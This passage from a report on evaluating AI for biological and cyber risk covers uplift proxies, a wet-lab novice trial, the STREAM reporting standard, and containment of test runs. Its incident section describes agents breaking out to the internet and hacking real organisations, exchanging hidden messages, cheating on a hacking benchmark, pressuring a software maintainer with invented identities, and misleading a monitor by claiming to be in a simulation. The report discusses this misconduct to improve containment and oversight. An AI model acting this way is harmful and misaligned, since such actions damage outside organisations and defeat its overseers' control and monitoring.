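Here p and t are the proxy's and the target's values for a feature, w is the feature's weight, and Σ is the sum over all 18 features. In their example, the proxy is designing a protocol for making a harmless protein and the target is planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. They report a similarity of 0.78.

A second formula converts this into the probability that the proxy is valid:

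P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.75 + 1.59 × S)))

For S = 0.78, the part in the inner brackets is about 1.99 and the probability is 0.88. Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the coefficients 0.75 and 1.59 for illustration, so this is not a finding that the proxy has an 88% chance of being valid. The assumed values are also very generous, since two tasks with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being a valid pair, and raising the similarity to 1 would only increase this to 91%.

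Another problem is that the similarity formula, at least as printed in the January 2026 version, depends on the scale of the weights. They appear once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so doubling every weight halves the similarity, even though the features' relative importance hasn't changed. Vaccaro and colleagues print the feature values for their example. The products of the paired values add up to 5.42, the proxy's values to 9.0 and the target's to 10.0. If every weight is 1, the similarity S is 5.42/90, or about 0.06. If the weights are equal but sum to one, S is about 1.08. The paper doesn't give the biosecurity weights behind the 0.78, so readers can't reproduce it.

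Cosine similarity, a standard measure, avoids this problem because it divides by the lengths of the two lists of numbers. With equal weights, it gives 0.90 for the same example. Scoring groups of features separately is more informative. The similarity is 0.99 for the 14 features that describe the work and 0.65 for the four that describe the risk. An evaluator should want this pattern, because a safe proxy keeps the difficulty and removes the harm. A single score counts the difference in risk against the proxy, so putting a lot of weight on the risk features would penalize the proxy for being safe.

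In the appendix, a proxy counts as valid if uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target have a correlation of at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 means that one explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. The main text suggests a much stricter standard, under which the proxy would have to explain more than 25% of the variation.

To estimate the coefficients instead of assuming them, researchers would have to measure uplift on both the proxy and the target for many pairs of tasks, which nobody can do for the most dangerous targets. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest showing that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before extending the result to less similar ones. But if all the pairs in the data are harmless, the formula has to extrapolate to a target that differs from them in exactly the features that describe risk.

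The list of features may be more useful than the score, because an evaluator who fills it in has to write down where the proxy and the hazard differ. The evaluator can then look for evidence on each difference.

### Calibrating cheap tests against human trials

SecureBio's correlates of uplift are cheap tests that would stand in for repeated human trials. They start with people instead of descriptions of tasks. The name comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured immune response that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine will work.

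To find such correlates, researchers need detailed records of what participants asked the models and what they did with the answers. The trials also have to cover several models so that there are differences between models to explain. For each difficulty in the records, the researchers need a benchmark task that tests the same thing, with scores for the same models. If no benchmark captures a difference found in the records, someone can write a new one.

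Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical version, in which a weighted sum of benchmark scores predicts uplift. They measure uplift as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. Developers would use the prediction for each minor model update and run human trials only as spot checks or when predicted uplift exceeds a set threshold.

We currently have too little data to fit such a formula. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public studies contains nine uplift ratios, spread over four kinds of task. No kind of task has more than four ratios, and a formula with four adjustable weights can usually fit four results perfectly even if the benchmarks have nothing to do with uplift. The ratios are also noisy. For drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, the table gives 2.1 from Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a later Anthropic report gives 1.5 for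 the same model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* comes closer to what is needed for calibration. The researchers compared novices with and without access to language models, using several models and eight sets of biosecurity tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They found substantial uplift. But participants did all the work on a computer, so a benchmark calibrated on these results would predict success at computer-based tasks but might not do so for laboratory work.

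One reader of SecureBio's essay likes the idea but expects it to be hard to carry out. Researchers would have to judge whether a participant failed because the model gave bad information, whether a newer model would have answered better, and whether the better answer would have changed the outcome. The reader thinks it is more realistic to do case studies showing that newer models no longer make a particular mistake.

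Performance on a safe task can stop correlating with hazardous ability, even if it once correlated well. SecureBio warns that once scores affect decisions, developers have reasons to influence them, and the gap between a model's score and its real ability can widen. Researchers would have to repeat the human trials from time to time to check that the correlation still holds.

### Epoch AI's critique and the evaluators' reply

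Epoch AI reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biological evaluations by June 2025 and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It found high scores ambiguous because benchmarks almost always leave out real-world complications.

Epoch also found many evaluations impossible to interpret. In one trial, Anthropic set a threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. No model could have reached it if the maximum score was 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Epoch accepts that some details could help an attacker, but doubts that this explains all the secrecy.

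Epoch's third complaint is that the tests hardly address manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important. Even the trials with human participants were often text-based. Epoch is unsure how much weight these objections deserve, because virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories. It supported Anthropic's stricter safeguards because it thought nobody could rule the risk out.

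SecureBio, which builds such evaluations, accepts much of this. It replies that critics who dismiss evaluations altogether are demanding evidence the field can't keep producing for every new model. It also thinks realistic tasks based on real bottlenecks can improve validity. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe the team's effort to move from testing a model's knowledge of biology to testing whether the model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

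This answers the objection about quiz questions better than the one about secrecy. A test that closely follows a real threat may have to stay private, and then outsiders can't check whether it is valid. SecureBio suggests sharing such tests with outside auditors and publishing detailed accounts of the method, but admits this is only a partial solution. Developers could fix some of the problem at no risk by publishing the maximum score on a test, which wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

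Epoch and SecureBio make similar proposals about physical obstacles. Epoch suggests that developers could run laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release. SecureBio would use a small number of such studies as reference points for cheaper tests on the models released in between.

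## A laboratory trial that used a harmless virus

The largest laboratory study of AI uplift so far is a randomised trial by Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks that model the construction of a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. About half had language models as well as the internet, and they were no more likely than the others to complete the core tasks.

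The trial was less demanding than the hypothetical gold-standard test described by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

### The three stages in the trial

The trial's parts fit the three stages of backward design well, although Hong and colleagues do not present it that way. They wanted to understand whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. An essay by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes this as the only threat model the trial directly addressed.

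The question specified the actor, the help and the comparison. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the results do not show how well the safeguards work. The comparison group had the same internet access but no language models, so the trial measured marginal risk.

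For the second stage, the researchers publicly registered a main outcome before participants started. Success required completing all three core tasks, because failing any one would prevent a person from constructing a virus. The researchers also committed to a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for an improvement in the AI group. An independent statistician assigned people to the groups, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

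The tasks came third. The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring tiny amounts of liquid), cell culture (keeping human cells alive), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence. Participants produced adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease and cannot replicate by itself. The designers also kept the tasks from forming one continuous process, so nobody who completed them had carried out a whole virus project.

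Hong and colleagues changed three rules after the trial began. On the second day, they relaxed the standard for moving on from micropipetting because few people were meeting it. After the laboratory work ended, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, which was unrealistic given how little material they had supplied. They also switched to a statistical test that suits small numbers of successes. They made the last two changes before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen those changes to favour either result.

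### The main result

The trial ran from June to August 2025 and had 39 four-hour sessions. Participants got safety training and four hours of general training in using language models, but no laboratory instruction. They had to find their own procedures, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

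Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

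Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core sequence, compared with four of the 77 in the AI group. The test found no sign that the AI group did better (P = 0.759). These figures count as failures the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

So few participants completed all three core tasks that, as Active Site points out, one or two lucky ones can swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, only about 1% of the internet group and 2% of the AI group would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, presumably because a few able people succeeded at everything.

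### What nine completions can rule out

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They needed about 75 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large if it existed (90% power). The tasks were much harder than expected, and so few people succeeded that the trial could reliably detect only very large effects.

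Suppose that language models really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. The formula gives about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as the trial had. The exact test that the researchers used would need about 280.

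Hong and colleagues made a similar calculation after the trial. They estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They put the chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, at 73%.

With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the exact test to show a statistically significant uplift. Ten successes, about twice the internet group's rate, would not have been significant.

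The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. They are fairly good evidence against a fourfold increase.

The registered rule could have established uplift, but it did not specify what result would rule it out. To rule it out, the researchers would have needed to set the largest increase they considered tolerable in advance, then check that the whole interval fell below it. This trial would have ruled out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. However, anyone who chooses tripling as the limit now would be doing so after seeing the interval.

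### What the milestones add

A trial loses much of its information when the outcome it measures is rare, because a participant who almost succeeded counts the same as one who never started. Outcomes that about half the participants reach are more informative. By the same formula, detecting a doubling from 30% to 60% takes only about 31 people per group.

Hong and colleagues had registered an easier milestone for each task besides the full success criterion. The AI group reached the milestone more often in every task except virus production. But the milestones came fairly late in each task, so someone who missed one might have made real progress or almost none. The researchers therefore divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning.

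The 22 steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. Treating them as independent coin flips would therefore overstate the evidence. On that assumption, a result at least this lopsided in the AI group's favour would happen about once in 180,000 tries. If each task counts as one coin flip instead, all four would favour the AI group one time in 16. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model of progress through the steps and estimated the probability that language models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

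The clearest difference on a single task was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was a little larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant (P = 0.025). The second comparison deserves some caution because it excludes people based on what they did after joining their groups. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of at least one false positive.

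Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates each task's effect partly from the others. They estimate that language models multiply the success rate for a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, even though the AI group had fewer completions, because it draws on data from the individual tasks, where that group mostly did better. Pooling the data this way is reasonable if language models help about equally with different tasks, but the cloning results give some reason to doubt that they do.

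The researchers tried several models and got broadly similar pooled estimates, so the result probably doesn't depend on which model they chose. But the pooled estimate should count for less than the registered outcome because they decided to pool after seeing how few people had succeeded. The estimate is useful for planning the next trial, which could register progress through the steps as a main outcome.

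Progress measures also depend on recording each step correctly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks. One part of the cloning task was to choose the right pieces of DNA, which people can do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several pieces that happened to include the right ones. The reanalysis instead checked what people used in their last attempt. Only 33 had the right pieces, and 29 of those also had the right method.

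This does not affect the main result, which depended on finished products, but it changes the explanation for it. Twelve people in the AI group completed the cloning task. If 56 had started the practical work with a sound plan, the success rate would be 21%, and a lack of manual skill would look like the main obstacle. With 29, the rate is 41%. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who accepted bad advice may also have been less careful in the laboratory.

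### Why novices did better at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the computer-based study from the same year, found a much larger effect. It had 57 participants. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did one long coding task with or without the models.

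*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, which was higher than the experts' score.

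If language models had multiplied the odds of completing the laboratory tasks by 4.16, the computer study's estimate, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, or roughly 17 people. Only four succeeded, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the laboratory trial could easily have missed an effect near the bottom of the computer study's interval.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the studies differed in more than the manual skill they required. The computer study gave participants questions that experts had written, while participants in the laboratory had to work out what to ask. A wrong choice of material in the laboratory can also ruin every later step, whereas a wrong answer on a test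 affects only that question.

Bad advice from the models seems to have been part of the problem. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like.

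The two studies had opposite results for work with DNA sequences. The computer study's largest gain was on a coding task about DNA fragments, where novices scored 77.8% with the models and 16.7% without. In the laboratory, the models misled people most clearly about which pieces of DNA to choose. The tasks differed, but the models were from the same generation. The participants in the computer study could program, which may have made them better at getting the models to analyse sequences with code.

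The models gave novices an advantage on every computer task except a virology design problem, on which novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everybody the key scientific paper, so one possible explanation is that the models mainly help people find the right source. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

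Neither group of novices seems to have used the models as effectively as it could have. On one molecular biology test, language models alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could consult them scored 25.3%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the models. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

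### What the trial leaves untested

Nobody in the trial worked with a dangerous organism. Active Site notes that adeno-associated virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, so a novice who can build it may be unable to build influenza. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or complete one project from start to finish. These differences make the trial easier than a real attack, but a real attacker could take much longer than 156 hours and might be more motivated.

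The omission of people with some training is more serious, because they need less help and are more likely to recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. According to the METR essay, trials with experts would probably be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight. Active Site suggests extending its method to groups such as PhD students.

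The models in the trial are now old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. The researchers think a new trial could find greater uplift. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study, but nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models.

A survey gives some indication of how people would interpret such results. Before the trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists overestimated the success rates most. Respondents also estimated the probability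 of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The survey also asked about possible results of a 2026 repeat. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. These estimates are opinions from people who had just been wrong about the trial, but they are now on record. The median respondent expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in the repeat, but made that forecast before the reanalysis found how often bad advice had misled people.

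Repeating the trial need not be especially expensive. The METR essay puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Staff time was the larger problem, because four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Developers also released four new leading models while it was running.

The essay therefore proposes trials about twice a year, much as Epoch AI did. This works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards on a released model after a bad result. A developer that has let people download the model cannot do that, so it would need the evidence before release.

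## Keeping the test and its report from spreading the hazard

A safe task can still lead to harm if the system acts outside the test or if the evaluators publish something that helps an attacker. Between January and July 2026, AI models broke into the computers of several real organisations during computer-security evaluations. The evaluators usually found out days or months later.

### Test runs that reached real systems

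In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards and were not supposed to have internet access. But they could install software through an internal service, and they exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet and leave each other messages.

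Agents had first left such messages on 12 May, during training, and an OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May. When the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the people leading the response did not know about the messages. The responders rebuilt the service and evaluations resumed, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways out. On 11 July the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers, and they obtained some private data. OpenAI's security alert did not come until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

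The agents were mostly trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, by finding the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

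OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed. In one incident, the fictional company that the model had to attack shared its name with a real website. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

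Anthropic had told these models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments. Irregular was formerly called Pattern Labs, where Gekker and colleagues worked.

Models from OpenAI and Meta also reached the internet during Irregular's tests and attacked outside organisations. A Meta spokesperson said that the company's Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company, according to a news report quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger. Irregular stressed that none of the incidents was a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That is accurate in a narrow sense, since the models did not have to break out of anything. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes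 that Irregular also lists Google as a customer, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* attributes the disclosed incidents only to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. US Rep. Casar's office had criticised the company for taking roughly three months to notice the April incident.

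Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, it added biased reasoning and recklessness as causes. When its researchers replayed parts of the incident involving Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

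AISI had given its models internet access on purpose. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

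Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, however, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

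All three organisations stopped testing when they found the problem. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By 31 August it had resumed its own evaluations and those of outside partners, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused.

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July and later paused some training of its latest models. On 26 August some research was slowly restarting, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. AISI stopped all related evaluations on 28 July and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Its later results on Zero Energy, the simulated company network, show that it has resumed cyber testing.

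### Containing the next run

Evaluators should verify before every run that the test environment is isolated. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to keep cyber tests offline by default, with no outside connection except the one to the model. Evaluators should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should instruct it to stop and report if it gets out.

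This check would probably have caught the open connection in Irregular's tests. It might not have been enough at OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox but did not know about the flaws the agents used. The service for installing software was connected to the internet, so an agent that took control of it could get online. Evaluators therefore need to trace what each permitted connection can reach and have other protections in case they miss something.

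The model also needs an acceptable way to give up. Anthropic reports that in the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic wants evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents facing an impossible task often look for solutions outside the rules. However, a hard test can be more convincing when its designers have not planted a solution, as with Zero Energy. In such a test, evaluators could let the agent end the run by reporting that it is stuck, and record this as a failure but not as misbehaviour.

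Instructions should state which systems the model may attack. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the model may discover that it does have access and then doubt whether anything it sees is real. Instructions can't replace isolation, however. When Souly and colleagues stated the scope explicitly in their simulations, unsanctioned actions became much rarer but did not disappear.

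Evaluators should write the stopping conditions, like the acceptance rule, before the run. For the malicious-insider example, these might read: "The monitor will end the run and cut its connections if the agent contacts an address outside the test network, uses a password the test did not supply, or leaves a message for another run. Anyone on the team may stop a run. Only the head of security may restart it, after finding the cause and checking all the other runs."

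The restart condition matters because OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July before the people in charge understood what had caused the outage. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is much better than waiting days, but an agent can do a lot in 30 minutes, so it makes sense for software to block the most dangerous actions immediately.

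Stopping conditions should not depend entirely on what the model writes about its intentions. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody would be harmed. Anthropic's new monitors that can block actions during a run reliably caught this behaviour.

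Before connecting a test to anything real, the evaluator should ask whether a less realistic version could meet the same acceptance rule. In the insider example, the developer would restrict the model if it succeeded on 12 or more of 119 tasks. If the model reaches 12 offline, an online test can't change the decision. Failing every task offline is weaker evidence, since a real employee could look things up. Putting a fixed copy of reference works and common tools inside the test network would remove much of that difference.

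AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, though a fixed copy of those tools might have been enough. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. If the claim is about an attacker who researches targets online, an offline test will leave out that important step, and the evaluator may have to accept a narrower claim.

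### Specific tests and outside scrutiny

Publishing a test that closely follows a real threat creates an information hazard, but keeping it private, as SecureBio acknowledged, prevents outsiders from checking it. Publishing a test can also make it less valid. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident found the public paper and code for ExploitGym, which made it easy to work out the answers. They also read that a correct answer would not count unless they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test did not check which method they used, but many agents kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy the requirement, days after they had found the right answer.

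Restricted review is a compromise in which the evaluator shows the sensitive material to a few trusted outsiders. Its value depends on what they are allowed to see. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and June.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

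Reviewers also have to protect the access they receive. In August, METR (2026) reported noticing unexplained use of an AI company's models through its own access, which it traced to one of its researchers' compromised machines. METR was not paying for the usage, so cost did not limit how much the intruder could use. Each time a developer gives another reviewer access to a model without safeguards, it therefore adds a place from which someone could steal that access.

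An evaluator can also publish the method and withhold the items. How much readers learn then depends on which details the evaluator reports. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted by The Record, said of Irregular's account of its incidents that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular did not give the total number of incidents, using words such as "several" and "a handful" instead. AISI named the models, counted the actions and said when it detected them. These details would not help anyone repeat the attacks, so Irregular could probably have published similar figures safely.

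### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 standard, specifies what a developer should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues drafted it and revised it with feedback from 23 experts. An assessor gives full, half or no credit for each of its 28 items, which are divided into six groups. The information must appear in the developer's own report on the model, so a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper does not count.

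**Threat relevance (3 items).** The report should:

- Name the capability that the test measures and the threat model it informs.
- State which scores would rule the capability in or out, and whether the evaluator chose them before the test.
- Give a sample question and answer, and explain whether they are typical.

One of the standard's examples blacks out most of the question and answer. A reader can still see that the question asks for a detailed laboratory protocol and is slightly harder than the median, and can tell roughly how long the answer is.

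**Test construction, grading and scoring (9 items).** Three of these apply to every test. The report should:

- State the number of questions and, if the evaluator used only some of them, how they chose those.
- Describe the answer format and scoring method.
- Explain who wrote the answer key and how anyone checked it.

If people grade the answers, the report should also:

- Describe the graders' qualifications and recruitment.
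- Describe the grading process, including whether the graders knew which answers came from a model.
- State how closely the graders agreed.

If a model grades the answers, the report should instead:

- Identify the grading model and any changes to it.
- Describe its instructions and how it produces a score.
- State whether anyone compared its scores with those of experts or another automated grader.

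**Model elicitation (3 items).** The report should:

- Identify the exact version tested, and whether it is the one that the developer released.
- List the safeguards that were active and any changes to the elicitation.
- Describe the prompts, tools and other elicitation techniques in enough detail to interpret the score.

**Model performance (3 items).** The report should:

- Give representative figures, such as the average and highest scores.
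- Give the uncertainty and the number of runs.
- Include results under other test conditions.

**Baseline performance (5 items).** If people took the test for comparison, the report should:

- Describe who they were and how the evaluators recruited them.
- Give their scores and explain how their test differed from the model's.
- Explain what the evaluators did to get their best performance.

If nobody did, the report should:

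- Explain why a human comparison was inappropriate or impractical.
- Provide and explain another comparison.

**Results interpretation (5 items).** Developers can cover these once for several evaluations. The report should:

- State an overall conclusion about the model's capabilities or risk and connect it to the evidence.
- State what would have shown the conclusion to be wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance.
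- Predict how well models will perform in the near future.
- State how much time people had to interpret the results before deployment.
- Describe any notable disagreements about the results.

Developers may omit sensitive details without losing credit if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in the report. The statement's value depends on what the reviewer did. Readers learn very little from "We received the test questions", but "We checked 50 randomly chosen questions and agreed with the answer key on 48" gives them useful evidence without revealing any questions.

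The standard measures reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. They designed it for benchmarks, and it may be insufficient for red teaming or studies of human uplift. None of the 28 items covers isolation or unsanctioned actions during the test. This is understandable for a set of biology questions, but a version for cyber evaluations would need to cover both.

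### Comparing evaluations across countries

Two organisations can follow the same reporting standard and still produce results that can't be compared. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, have convened a group to work on this problem. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes the group's participants as evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, with technical input from SecureBio.

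The group will identify which conditions must match before people can compare two scores. For example, changing a model's reasoning effort from "high" to "max" can affect its score, but evaluators don't always report the setting. The group will also connect tested capabilities to published threat models, assess whether published tests are valid and reliable, and specify what further evidence people need before they use a result to decide on safeguards or release.

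The planned products are a research agenda, a taxonomy of evaluations, a shared reporting template and an exercise in interpretation. In the exercise, participants will use the same finding to make decisions about safeguards, deployment and release. If they disagree, the group will try to find out whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different threats or had different thresholds. This could be particularly useful because two governments might agree about a score and still disagree about whether to allow a release.

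Participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only at a general level. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, unpublished technical details or biological protocols. The membership list is private. These rules probably make it easier for evaluators from rival countries to take part, but they prevent the group from checking private tests directly. The group can recommend comparisons of those tests, which organisations would have to run themselves. It will not certify models or decide whether anyone may release them.

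### What to disclose and what to withhold

The following template combines STREAM's items with lessons from the 2026 incidents. If evaluators withhold information, they should state what kind it is, why they withheld it and who has reviewed it. They should tell affected organisations about an incident before publishing an account of it, and give software makers time to fix any flaws.

| Part of the evaluation | Publish | Withhold from the public |
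|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | The actor, type of harm, capability and comparison | An ordered list of steps that could serve as a plan |
| Acceptance rule | The thresholds, when the evaluator set them, and any later changes | Details that would identify a hazardous step |
| Tasks | The number, format and general subject, with a redacted example | The full questions and answers |
| Scoring | The maximum score, the graders' qualifications and how closely they agreed | Parts of the marking scheme that reveal hazardous answers |
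| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards, types of tools and number of attempts | Exact prompts for hazardous tasks and ways around safeguards |
| Results | Average and best scores, uncertainty, refusals and comparison scores | Hazardous outputs |
| Containment | Whether the model had internet access, how the evaluator verified isolation, and who could stop the run | Details that would help someone evade the monitoring |
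| Incidents | The models, dates, number of actions, harm and general cause | Working attack methods, unfixed flaws and victims' private data |
| Outside review | Who reviewed the evaluation, what they could see and what they concluded | The restricted material itself |

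## What a failure, a success or a passed-out test justifies

A model may fail a dangerous-capability evaluation because it lacks the ability, or because of weak elicitation, a refusal, deliberate underperformance or a fault in the task. An evaluator has to check for each of the other causes before using the failure to rule out the capability.

### Explaining a failure

Weak elicitation can hide an ability almost completely. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When a later project gave the same model better tools and a better way of organising its work, the model exploited 71% of these flaws on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

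A second team can check for this by spending more time and using different tools to see if the score rises. If it doesn't, weak elicitation becomes less likely, though nobody can rule out that another method would work. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't put an upper limit on what a model can do.

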